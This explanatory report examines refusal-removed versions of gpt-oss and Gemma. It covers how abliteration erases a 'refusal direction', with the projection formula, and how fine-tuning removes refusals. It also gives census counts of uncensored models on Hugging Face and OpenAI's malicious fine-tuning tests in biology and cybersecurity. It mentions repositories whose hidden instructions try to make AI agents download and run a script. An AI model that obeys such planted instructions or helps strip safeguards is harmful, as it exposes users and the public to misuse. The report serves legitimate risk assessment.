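# Refusal-removed versions of gpt-oss and Gemma: lost refusals or new dangerous capability?

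## The gpt-oss and Gemma models and how their refusals are removed

gpt-oss and Gemma are two families of large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text how to continue and answer it. OpenAI makes the first family and Google the second. The models behind ChatGPT and Google's Gemini app stay on their makers' servers, but gpt-oss and Gemma are open-weight models: the companies publish the trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run, alter and redistribute them. Both companies train these models to decline requests they class as harmful, a response known as refusal. Outsiders have since published many modified copies, or derivatives, that no longer refuse.

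A refusal-removed model that answers a dangerous question may have gained a new capability, or it may be giving an answer that the original model could have given but was trained to withhold. Which is true depends partly on how the refusals were removed, because only some methods can add new knowledge to a model.

### The two families

OpenAI released gpt-oss on 5 August 2025. Goldman (2025) reported in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* that it was the company's first language model with public weights since GPT-2. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists two sizes, one with 116.8 billion parameters and one with 20.9 billion. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, in which only a few of the many internal blocks process any given piece of text. About 5.1 billion parameters are active at a time in the larger model and 3.6 billion in the smaller. Because OpenAI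 also stored most of the weights in a compressed format, the larger model fits on a single data-centre chip with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller runs on a machine with 16 GB, which many laptops have. Both models handle only text and write out a chain of reasoning before they answer.

The Gemma family is older than gpt-oss and has more models. TechTarget lists the sizes in its first three generations. According to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemma 4* (2026), the fourth generation came out on 2 April 2026. Google added a fifth size to that generation in June with *Introducing Gemma 4 12B*.

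| Release | Date | Sizes, in billions of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | February 2024 | 2, 7 |
| Gemma 2 | June 2024 (smallest size in July) | 2, 9, 27 |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | 1, 4, 12, 27 |
| gpt-oss | August 2025 | 20.9, 116.8 |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 (12B size in June) | 2.3, 4.5, 12, 26, 31 |

The sizes listed for the two smallest Gemma 4 models are "effective" sizes, which leave out large lookup tables. With those tables included, the models have about 5 and 8 billion parameters. The 26-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts with 3.8 billion parameters active for each token. The other four are dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token.

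Size is a poor guide to ability across model generations. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) lists scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, of 84.3% for the 31-billion-parameter model and 42.4% for its nearest predecessor, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. The smallest Gemma 4, built for phones, scored 43.4%. Part of the jump comes from a "thinking mode" that Gemma 3 lacked. OpenAI reports 80.1% for the larger gpt-oss at its highest reasoning setting, without tools. These tests cover ordinary science and don't directly measure dangerous capability, but the scores do mean that removing refusals from a 2026 model gives access to much more capability than removing them from a 2024 model of similar size.

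### What open weights allow

A company that serves a closed model runs it on its own servers, where it can filter requests and answers, watch for abuse, close accounts and quickly replace the model. Users who download an open-weight model can run it without any of these controls. Google's *Gemma 4* launch post advertises users' control as a benefit, saying that the smaller models run entirely offline and that developers get "complete control over your data, infrastructure, and models."

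gpt-oss and Gemma 4 are released under Apache 2.0, a standard permissive open-source licence that lets people modify and redistribute the models, including commercially. Earlier Gemma models came under Google's own terms of use. OpenAI also attaches a usage policy to gpt-oss. Breaking the policy may give OpenAI grounds for complaint, but the policy doesn't change what the model does.

Neither company can take back a model it has released. It can remove its own download page and publish a safer version, but the copies people already have will keep working. OpenAI acknowledges in its model card that once the weights are out, determined attackers could train the models to get past refusals or "directly optimize for harm", and that the company could neither add protections nor revoke access. For Gemma, the number of copies alone would make a recall hopeless, since Farabet and Lacombe (2026),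 in *Inside the Gemmaverse*, put the family's downloads at more than a billion. Google DeepMind says it remains committed to monitoring how people use its open models. Monitoring can work for derivatives on public sites and for services built on them, but hardly for a copy on a disconnected laptop.

So any protection the developer wants a user's copy to have must be in the weights at release, and the user can change those weights.

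### How a model learns to refuse

A language model learns to refuse late in its training. In the long first stage, called pre-training, it learns to predict the next piece of text, across trillions of pieces for gpt-oss. Most of what the model can recall about chemistry, law or cooking comes from this stage. After pre-training, the model continues documents well but follows instructions unreliably, and the developer has not yet trained it to refuse requests.

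The next stage is post-training, which OpenAI describes as having two phases for gpt-oss, much like those it uses for its closed models. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, the developer collects requests paired with good responses and adjusts the weights to make similar responses more likely. In the second, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. If the examples answer harmful requests with polite refusals, or the grader scores such refusals highly, the model learns to refuse.

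To train gpt-oss to refuse, OpenAI used deliberative alignment, a method that trains a model on written safety rules and teaches it to reason through them before it answers. Google DeepMind gives less detail about Gemma 4. It says that it filtered unsafe examples out of the post-training data and trained the models to follow policies against five kinds of content: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as instructions for real-world harm, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. It reports "minimal policy violations" in tests with no external filters, and few unjustified refusals, but gives no figures for either. These two goals conflict, because a model that refused every request would commit no violations but would be useless. The developer therefore has to choose which requests the model should refuse, and training builds that choice into the weights.

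According to the Google DeepMind model card for Gemma 4, Google publishes each model in two versions, one straight from pre-training and one after instruction tuning. A Gemma 4 that never went through refusal training has therefore been public from the start, but it also lacks the training that makes the other version a usable assistant. People remove refusals from the tuned version because the rest of that training can stay.

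OpenAI also filtered harmful material, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, out of the text before pre-training. Such filtering limits a model's capability, meaning what it can do when it doesn't refuse, whereas refusal training changes which requests the model is willing to answer and leaves its underlying knowledge in place.

A model can refuse a question that it is able to answer. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked the 7-billion-parameter Gemma about the benefits of yoga for physical health, which it normally answers. When they strengthened one pattern in the model's internal activity and asked again, it refused. The change had not removed the model's knowledge of yoga, so the refusal alone did not show that it was unable to answer.

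### The refusal direction

The pattern that Arditi and colleagues strengthened is called the refusal direction, and it can also be removed. As a model processes a request, it passes a long list of numbers from one stage to the next. In both gpt-oss models, the list has 2,880 entries. One can picture such a list as a point in a space with one dimension per entry. Requests that the model treats alike tend to produce nearby points.

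Arditi and colleagues recorded this activity while models read harmful requests and while they read harmless ones. They averaged the activity for each group and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is an arrow from the typical harmless request to the typical harmful one, and scaling it to length 1 gives the refusal direction, r.

To erase the direction from some activity x, one measures how much of x lies along r and takes that much away:

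x' = x − r(r·x)

Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives r·x, the amount of x that points along r. Removing that part leaves x', which has no component along r and is unchanged in every direction at right angles to r.

A two-dimensional example shows both the strength and the weakness of this method. Suppose the first coordinate carries useful information about the subject of a request and the second carries the signal that leads to refusal. If harmless requests average (5, 0) and harmful ones average (5, 4), the difference is (0, 4), which scales to the unit vector r = (0, 1). A request with activity (5, 2) has 0 × 5 + 1 × 2 = 2 along r. Subtracting that amount gives (5, 0), so the refusal signal is gone and the subject information is unchanged.

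Now suppose that the harmful requests also differ from the harmless ones in subject matter, so that they average (8, 4). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). This direction mixes the refusal signal with the useful coordinate. An ordinary request with activity (5, 0) carries no refusal signal, but the amount along r is still 0.6 × 5 = 3. Subtracting three times r, which is (1.8, 2.4), leaves (3.2, −2.4). The edit has cut the useful coordinate by more than a third and put a meaningless value in the other one. A model edited like this might refuse less but also answer worse, even on questions it never refused.

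In a real model, the modifier can apply the same subtraction permanently to the weights, so that the altered model no longer produces activity along r. This is the original form of abliteration. The modifier can then publish the altered model like any other, and whoever downloads it needs no special knowledge to use it.

Arditi and colleagues tested the idea on 13 chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, including the two first-generation Gemma models. The unaltered models refused nearly all of a set of harmful test requests. Erasing the direction sharply reduced these refusals, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, as in the yoga case. Together, the two results are much stronger evidence than either alone, because the first shows that refusal depends on the direction and the second shows that the direction can cause refusal.

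The edited models scored close to the originals on standard tests of general knowledge, science and school mathematics, but consistently lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Some TruthfulQA questions are close to topics that models tend to refuse, which may explain the drop. In terms of the example, the real directions were nearer to (0, 1) than to (0.6, 0.8), but not exactly (0, 1). The edit also removes only one of a real model's thousands of dimensions, which helps limit the damage.

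Arditi and colleagues present their work as evidence that a refusal direction exists and don't claim to have found the best way to extract it. They named the direction for its effect when changed, and they leave open what it represents inside the model, perhaps something closer to "harm" or "danger". Their 13 models predate gpt-oss and the later Gemmas, so the scores may not apply to those models. Later edits remove several directions or instead search for an optimised change to the weights. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) finds mixed evidence that a single direction controls refusal.

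### What the edit can add

This form of abliteration erases the model's refusal direction without adding knowledge. The modifier needs some requests to find that direction, but the procedure doesn't teach the model the answers to them. If OpenAI's filter did keep a piece of biology out of gpt-oss, and the model can't work it out from what it did learn, erasing the refusal direction won't supply it.

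Removing refusals can raise a model's test score without adding knowledge, because the model now answers questions it used to refuse. For example, on a test of 100 questions about a sensitive subject, the original model might refuse 40 and get 45 of the other 60 right. An edited copy might answer all 100 and get 75 right. Both models are right on three quarters of the questions they answer, so the whole 30-point increase comes from answering more questions. A higher score can also hide damage from the edit. If the edited copy got only 60 right, it would still beat the original's score while being less accurate on the questions it answered.

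The distinction between removing a model's refusals and giving it new capabilities matters a great deal for judging a release. A developer that wants to know the most its model could do in the wrong hands has to measure it with the refusals removed. The distinction may seem academic to someone who wants the answers, since a model that refuses is of no use to them, whatever it is capable of.

### Fine-tuning, which can do more

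The other main way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which is further training of the released weights on new examples or rewards. The developers used the same process to train the models to refuse, and other people can use it for different purposes.

One use of fine-tuning is to remove only the refusals. In this anti-refusal training, the modifier rewards the model for complying with harmful requests, or trains it on examples of compliance, without trying to teach it a new skill. The result resembles that of abliteration but takes more work to achieve. Arditi and colleagues point out that their abliteration edit needs no training run and no examples of harmful answers, whereas earlier work that removed refusals by fine-tuning relied on one or both. Fine-tuning also changes many weights at once in whatever way fits the examples, so its side effects are harder to describe than those of abliteration's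 single subtraction.

Fine-tuning can also teach a model new skills, which abliteration cannot do. Google's launch post for Gemma 4 gives two harmless examples. The Bulgarian institute INSAIT built BgGPT, a model that puts Bulgarian first, and Google worked with Yale University on Cell2Sentence-Scale, a cell biology model that the company credits with helping to find new pathways for cancer therapy. Such skill training can leave a model able to do things that the original could not, and nothing in the mathematics restricts it to harmless subjects. In practice, it is limited by the need for good training data, computing power, and people who know the field well enough to tell right answers from wrong ones.

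A modifier can also remove a model's refusals and train it for dangerous capability at the same time. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss, when it trained internal copies to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity.

Anti-refusal training can be hard to distinguish from skill training in practice, though the two differ clearly in principle. For example, a model may be trained on harmful requests paired with detailed answers. If the answers contain only what the model could already have produced, the training changes its willingness to answer. If they contain correct information that the model lacked, it may learn some of it, whether or not the modifier intended that. If they are wrong, the model may get worse. A derivative's published description seldom settles which of these happened, since the label "uncensored" means that a model has stopped refusing but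 doesn't indicate how its refusals were removed. Determining whether the derivative can do more than the original requires testing the two side by side, with the original kept from refusing.

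## How many refusal-removed versions exist and who spreads them

Most refusal-removed derivatives are shared on Hugging Face, a website where anyone can publish or download models. Each model sits in its own folder, or repository, and the publisher chooses the name and description. To count these derivatives, researchers search for words such as "uncensored", then try to work out what each repository contains.

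### How many there are

10a Labs, a security research company, published the most recent census, *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, in September 2026. It covers repositories that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. The team searched for 55 terms, some of them Chinese or Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 accounts already known for such models. They then used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, to filter the 17,727 candidates, which removed 30% as false hits and left 12,360.

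Of these, 3,471 were derivatives whose publishers had removed the refusals themselves, which 10a Labs calls original uncensored models. Another 8,164 were compressed copies of such derivatives, an average of about 2.4 for each. The rest were 547 merges, which blend the weights of several models, and 178 training datasets. These totals are approximate because no human checked GPT-5's sorting and 10a Labs did not measure its error rate.

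Other counts give quite different numbers. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, found 8,608 repositories up to 9 September 2025. He counted copies together with the models they came from, and his search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", which can match models that were never altered to stop refusing. Lin, Li, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started from a small set of known examples, trained a program to recognise similar models, and found 11,598 among more than 700,000. Their most downloaded entry is Mistral-7B-v0.1, the name of the French company Mistral's own release, so their count probably includes models that never had refusals to remove.

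Journalists have counted these models by the labels that publishers attach. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* put the number of abliterated models on Hugging Face at over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models…*, reported more than 6,500 in July, using a slightly wider set of labels.

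| Source | Collected up to | What it counts | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Derivatives whose publishers removed the refusals | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | The same, plus copies, merges and datasets | 12,360 |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Repositories that match a keyword, copies included | 8,608 |
| Lin and colleagues | About March 2025 | Models that a trained program classed as uncensored | 11,598 |
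| NPR | May 2026 | Models listed as abliterated | Over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Models tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic | Over 6,500 |

For the number of distinct refusal-removed models, 3,471 is the best figure available, though it is nine months old and covers only one website.

Sokhansanj also tested whether such models behave as labelled by giving 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied, fully or partly, with 80.0% of the requests on average, against 19.2% for the unmodified ones. His preprint, posted a month earlier, had put the rates at 74.1% and 18.8%, and later work often repeats the older figure. Compliance rates can depend heavily on the grader. Sokhansanj compared five language models' grades with his own for 300 responses, and the best agreed with him on 99.7% and the worst on 68.3%. None of the 20 modified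 models came from Gemma or gpt-oss, so the 80% figure is at most weak evidence about modified versions of those models. It also measures only whether the models complied, not whether their answers were correct.

### How many come from Gemma and gpt-oss

According to 10a Labs, 57% of the refusal-removed models derive from Western models and 38% from Chinese ones. Gemma makes up 17% of the Western entries with a known base model, well behind Meta's Llama at 52%. Gemma therefore accounts for roughly a tenth of the whole census, or about 1,200 repositories including copies. Sokhansanj's figures are similar. Gemma's share of the repositories he studied was 4.2% before March 2025, when Google released Gemma 3, and 11.9% afterwards.

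Google counted more than 100,000 Gemma variants when it launched Gemma 4, so the refusal-removed ones are around 1% of the total.

10a Labs reports no separate share for gpt-oss. Llama, Gemma and Mistral account for 84% of the Western entries with a known base model, and gpt-oss and all other Western families share the remaining 16%. gpt-oss was public for only the last seven of the 26 months the census covers. Gemma 4 came out after that period, so the census includes none of its derivatives. The best counts available therefore mostly cover older and weaker models than the ones whose release is now in dispute.

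### Who makes them

10a Labs found at least 1,055 accounts that had removed refusals from a model and published the result. Of these, 61% published only one such model, while 22 accounts produced 31% of the total. Companies also take part. Venice.ai, which sells access to AI models, commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist, and other accounts then made 73 copies of it.

Until late 2025, abliterating a model took some knowledge of its internal workings. That November, the developer Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a free program that automates the job. NPR reports that it can finish in a few minutes. People published about 89 new refusal-removed models a month in the 22 months before the release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. If that pace has held since March, the total has nearly doubled.

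Heretic probably explains much of the jump, but not all of it. It accounted for 54% of new refusal-removed models in early 2026, leaving about 155 a month made in other ways, still well above the earlier 89. Some of those may be unlabelled Heretic models, since 21% of the original models in the census carry no sign of the method used. Heretic also seems to lead more people to publish repeatedly. About half of its users published only one model with it, compared with roughly 70% of those who used fine-tuning to remove refusals.

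### Why taking one down achieves little

People other than those who remove refusals do most of the copying. Only 24% of the accounts that remove refusals also publish compressed copies, and at least 1,011 accounts do the copying. These accounts mainly make models smaller. A model with 8 billion parameters, the most common size in Sokhansanj's data, takes about 16 GB at the usual precision of 16 bits per parameter. Rounding each parameter to 4 bits cuts that to about 4 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop. Derivatives of gpt-oss shrink less because OpenAI already released most of the weights at about 4 bits.

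Three accounts made 52% of the copies in the 10a Labs census. The largest, which made 36%, takes requests from the public and has handled about 3,000 request discussions. The third largest converts models of every kind, and only 6% of its output is refusal-removed. So part of the spread is a by-product of a general conversion service whose operator may not care whether a model refuses.

Models had an average of 2.4 copies each, but one producer's 192 models had about 1,800 copies, an average of more than nine each. The average for everyone else's models was just under two.

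If Hugging Face deletes the repository where a derivative first appeared, copies of it still work because each is a complete model. Some are under other accounts on the same site, others are on Ollama, a separate service for downloading models and running them on one's own computer, and many more are on users' disks. To succeed, a takedown would have to remove all the public copies at once, and anyone who had kept a private copy could still upload it again.

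A recent malware case shows that copies of a model can remain available after Hugging Face takes it down. Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, followed up a security firm's discovery of five malicious Hugging Face repositories, at least four of them advertised as uncensored or abliterated. Two contained a Windows trojan, and the other three contained hidden instructions meant to make AI agents download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November 2026. That same day, a file with the same digital fingerprint as one of the disabled files was still available on Ollama, where it had 173 downloads. Models that users want will be even harder to remove than ones that endanger them.

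Users may also organise to save models that a platform bans. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes this happening with image models. When the site Civitai announced that it would ban models imitating real people, its users used the chat service Discord to coordinate downloading the models and reuploading them to Hugging Face.

10a Labs argues that because copying is concentrated, platforms could affect far more copies by acting against a few large accounts than by acting against any single producer. The argument has some support. The second-largest copier, with 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face along with its models, though 10a Labs says other copies of those models persist elsewhere and doesn't count them. The effect of removing large accounts may not last, because compression is largely automatic and others can take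 over. Sokhansanj describes an account that was once among the most popular converters and has since become much less active, yet the supply kept growing. Removing the large accounts would make refusal-removed models harder to find and install, probably for a while, but they would still be available.

### What people use them for

Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads of the repositories in his census. One ordinary model, Alibaba's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, had 38.4 million. Downloads can exceed the number of users, because someone who runs a model on a fresh rented server each day downloads it each day. Lin and colleagues report an average of 15,461 downloads per model, or about 179 million in total, but that total includes the 20 million downloads of Mistral's own release.

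In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts had 60.6% of the downloads. Compressed models made up nearly half of the repositories but only 10.1% of downloads. The 10.1% is probably too low, because Sokhansanj inferred compression from labels and treated unlabelled repositories as uncompressed, and the largest copier alone had 21.5% of all downloads. The figure is therefore weak evidence that the copiers matter less than 10a Labs believes.

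Neither census covers what people do with a model after they download it. The nearest evidence comes from GitHub, a code-sharing site, where 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that use or recommend a refusal-removed model. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing software 16%. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began before Heretic appeared, at about the time Ollama matured, so easy installation seems to have mattered more to developers than the number of models available.

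10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious. Its definition covers software designed for hacking, fraud or malware, and also the much broader category of software for "content that specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails". The census lists 257 cybersecurity tools and nine malware generators. Even if all of these were malicious, 145 of the 411 would have to come from other categories, such as chatbots or sexual role-play. 10a Labs classed the remaining 75% of applications as "ambiguous" and reported none as harmless.

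The label shows that hundreds of people have built and openly shared software around these models with a harmful or transgressive stated purpose, but not that the software works, that anyone has used it to cause harm, or that it needed a refusal-removed model. Most of it has attracted little attention. The 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars in total, GitHub's equivalent of "likes", or around seven each. But a criminal with a working tool has good reason not to publish it, so a search of public code will miss the cases that matter most.

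### What the rules forbid

The newest models, gpt-oss and Gemma 4, are released under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no clause against removing refusals, though OpenAI's usage policy also applies to gpt-oss. Google advertises the licence's "well-understood terms for modification, reuse, and further development" as a benefit to developers.

The earlier Gemma models came with stricter conditions. Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* bind users to the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*, which forbids attempts to "override or circumvent safety filters". A refusal trained into the weights is arguably not a filter, but the same clause also forbids deliberately making Gemma or its derivatives break the rest of the policy, which bans generating malware and scams, among other things. The 1 April 2026 version of the terms applies only to the older models and refers users of Gemma 4 to its own licence, so the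 stricter rules cover the weaker models. Those rules did not stop people from publishing refusal-removed versions, since every Gemma derivative in the 10a Labs census dates from before Gemma 4.

Hugging Face can remove a model regardless of what its licence allows. ConductAtlas' *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, an archived copy of the site's content policy from May 2026, lists content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. Both are grounds for immediate action. Neither category clearly covers a general-purpose model that no longer refuses, because its publisher can argue that the model has no particular purpose, even though it may write malicious code on request. Hugging Face also reserves the right to act on content outside the listed categories, and ConductAtlas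 notes that it promises no notice period before doing so.

In practice, Hugging Face seems to act on what a publisher advertises. Stokel-Walker reports that it took down one model marketed for cyberattacks while many others stayed up. 何 (2026), in *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, summarises the same investigation and adds that the removed model was a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose publisher had described it as made for offensive cyber operations. Hugging Face removed it in early October but left up the same publisher's other models, which were advertised as unrestricted or abliterated. It also left up models from other accounts whose descriptions openly mentioned offensive use, which is hard to reconcile with any reading of the policy.

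Milder measures are patchy too. Lin and colleagues found a warning label, "Not-For-All-Audience", on only 16.5% of the models they identified as uncensored. Visitors can report a repository, but according to Hugging Face's *Moderation* page, a report opens a public discussion, which may deter people who don't want to be seen making one. Stricter enforcement may come too late to have much effect. Weidmann told NPR that he is already working to keep Heretic available in case platforms start removing abliterated models.

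## The developers' case: the worst case was tested before release

A developer that expects outsiders to remove its model's refusals can first remove them itself, measure the most the model can then do, and publish the weights only if the result falls below a danger threshold it set in advance. If the developer does this well, the thousands of refusal-removed models on Hugging Face are neither a surprise nor a failure, because the developer didn't rely on refusals when it decided to release the weights.

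The test is meant to give an upper bound on how dangerous any derivative of the model can be. If the most dangerous version the developer can make is still below the threshold, and no outsider can make a more dangerous one, then every derivative is below the threshold too, however it was made and however readily it complies. The release of Heretic, which automated abliteration three months after gpt-oss came out, doesn't weaken this argument, because the developer had already assumed that anyone could remove the refusals.

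Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had called for testing "a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model" in a comment to a US government agency, which it quotes in the gpt-oss model card. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that the teams behind the first Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 instead estimated possible harms from how often the released model refused unsafe requests. Such a test covers only the unmodified model, but an attacker can use a modified one.

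### What OpenAI counts as dangerous

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for tracking capabilities that could lead to severe harm. It covers three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in a category if it significantly increases the risk from existing routes to severe harm. In biology, this means that it meaningfully helps novices towards creating a known biological threat, compared with what they could do without the model.

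Nobody can safely test that directly. OpenAI instead tests the knowledge and skills such a novice would lack, mostly with questions that are harmless in themselves, and compares the model's scores with those of human experts. OpenAI acknowledges in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its judgements about the threshold rest on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would get from a model to a weapon.

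The second comparison was with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both biology and cybersecurity. A modified gpt-oss that can do no more than o3 should also be below High. This left little room for error in biology, where OpenAI was already treating another closed model, ChatGPT Agent, as High. It published that model's safety report on 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss. In cybersecurity, it judged all its existing models to be well below High.

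OpenAI did not do malicious fine-tuning for self-improvement, because it considered gpt-oss far from High capability in that area and thought a little extra training was unlikely to change that. It did run its self-improvement tests on both the released model and a version without refusals, and concluded that gpt-oss clearly lacked the necessary capability.

### The simulated attacker

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI called their test malicious fine-tuning (MFT). They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised training data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. This attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could do a lot of further training on the published one.

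The imagined attacker has a generous budget for modifying the model, about as much as the original training run cost. OpenAI reports that training the larger gpt-oss took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips, which comes to $4.2 million at an illustrative price of $2 an hour. The attacker also has OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software and the staff who know how to use it, which few real attackers could match.

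The team worked only with a nearly finished version of the larger model, always at its highest reasoning setting. They began with anti-refusal training by reinforcement learning, which cut refusals to nearly 0%. With mild adjustment of the training settings, the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, much as older models had after abliteration.

The team then trained for harmful capability, making one version as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity. They expected targeted gains rather than a large jump, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning across many subjects.

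OpenAI also gave an early draft and unpublished details of the method to three outside reviewers: the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and the AI evaluation group METR. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR (2025) made 17 of the recommendations, in a deliberately narrow review.

### Biology

The team trained the biology version to search the web as it reasoned, because earlier OpenAI models had done much better on biological risk tests when they could browse the web. They also trained it on public and in-house biology questions. In early experiments, gpt-oss lagged furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, the written procedures for experiments, so the team had o3 insert errors into existing protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

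They then ran four main tests. Experts with PhDs and at least a year of laboratory experience set the baselines for three of them. A "consensus" baseline is the score of the answers that the experts gave most often. An "80th percentile" baseline is the score of an expert who did better than about four in five of the others.

| Test | What it measures | Expert baseline | gpt-oss after MFT |
|---|---|---|---|
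| Gryphon Free Response | Long written answers about creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the baseline |
| Tacit Knowledge and Troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions about know-how that is rarely written down | 80% (consensus), 63% (80th percentile) | Between the two baselines |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Finding errors in commonly published protocols | 54% (consensus), 42% (median) | Below both baselines |
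| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below the baseline |

The model card gives 54% as the experts' consensus score on ProtocolQA, while Wallace and colleagues give it as the 80th percentile. This discrepancy doesn't change the result, because every model scored below the median expert's 42%.

The first and third tests show most clearly what removing refusals can and can't do. On Gryphon Free Response, the released gpt-oss scored 0% because it refused every question, but after MFT it scored above the experts. Much of this ability must have been there already, because OpenAI reports that the versions with only anti-refusal training also seemed able to combine relevant information on every stage the test covers. A developer that tested only the released model would have missed this ability.

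OpenAI checked that the model never refused on ProtocolQA, so any improvement had to come from browsing or new skill, not from removing refusals. Even after training aimed at this weakness, the model scored below the experts. It also scored below them on TroubleshootingBench, a harder test that OpenAI created after a reviewer asked for a check the model couldn't have seen in training. Scientists wrote down 52 protocols that they had used themselves and that couldn't be found online, then described what would go wrong if someone made a particular mistake. Twelve other experts took a version with one question per protocol.

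OpenAI's argument in biology relies heavily on these two results. The MFT model answered questions better than most experts but was worse than them at working out why an experiment had failed. OpenAI regards troubleshooting as an important obstacle for a novice, who has no colleague to ask. It also notes that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in laboratory work that requires visual observation.

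Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology version's improvement to anti-refusal training and browsing, though they don't give separate figures for the two. Their finding suggests that specialised biology training added comparatively little. Someone who only removed gpt-oss's refusals and connected it to a search tool might get much of the improvement without spending millions of dollars. The team also tried using more computing power on each question, by running several copies of the model and taking the most common answer, but the scores did not rise.

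The comparison with o3 used a version of o3 that had also been trained not to refuse, so refusals could not lower its scores. The MFT model beat o3 by one point on the Tacit Knowledge test and scored lower on the other three. In the model card, o3 leads on Tacit Knowledge as well. This may be because the model card uses the final release version of gpt-oss rather than the nearly finished one, but a one-point difference is too small to matter.

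SecureBio's tests were less favourable to OpenAI's case. The MFT model did about as well as o3 on average across four tests, which covered knowledge of human pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting, and expertise that only a few specialists have. SecureBio also used longer design tasks, tests of the model working as an agent, and manual probing by experts. According to OpenAI, SecureBio found the MFT model less reliable than o3 overall and its answers less deep. This evidence suggests that the worst-case gpt-oss is close to o3 in biology, and probably a little below it.

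OpenAI compared gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. These also refused some questions, so the team used jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) and repeated sampling to obtain answers. The MFT gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, but mostly by small margins. It was level with Kimi K2 on Tacit Knowledge, slightly ahead of DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and within the margin of error of all three on Gryphon Free Response. It had a clear lead only on TroubleshootingBench, where the original gpt-oss was also significantly better than the other open models.

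In this comparison, the other models received neither malicious fine-tuning nor the same tools as gpt-oss. With equal treatment, they would probably have scored higher, and the extra danger from gpt-oss would have looked smaller. For a company trying to show that its release adds little risk, overstating that risk is a safer error than understating it.

### Whether filtering the training data helped

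OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology-related datasets roughly in half. To see whether the cut had limited the model's capability, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model with similar scores on general science and mathematics tests but without the same cut in biology data. They gave both models the same anti-refusal training.

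Biology scores for gpt-oss and o4-mini were similar, and gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict. If halving the biology data had made a large difference, o4-mini should have done noticeably better.

This result counts against data reduction as a safeguard, though Wallace and colleagues also find some reassurance in it. If removing the data did little to weaken gpt-oss, an attacker may gain little by putting it back. The comparison doesn't settle either point, because it covers only a rough halving of broad biology data, and a fact that appears in many documents will often survive the loss of half of them. Removing every document that contains a rare and dangerous detail might weaken the model more. Wallace and colleagues themselves list retraining on the filtered documents among the things that could make the model more capable than their own version.

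### Cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, OpenAI expects most catastrophic harm to come from skilled attackers who use AI to automate and expand their operations. It therefore tested whether gpt-oss could carry out attacks on its own, rather than whether it could answer questions about them.

The team used capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 challenges, including all those at high school and university level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model worked in an isolated environment with a command-line terminal and standard security tools. It could also browse the web, but the team blocked sites that contained solutions and found no cases of cheating.

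For each challenge, OpenAI calculated how likely the model was to succeed at least once in 12 attempts. The training seemed to raise the score on professional challenges slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error and may have been chance. According to OpenAI, the trained model came within three percentage points of o3 but didn't overtake it.

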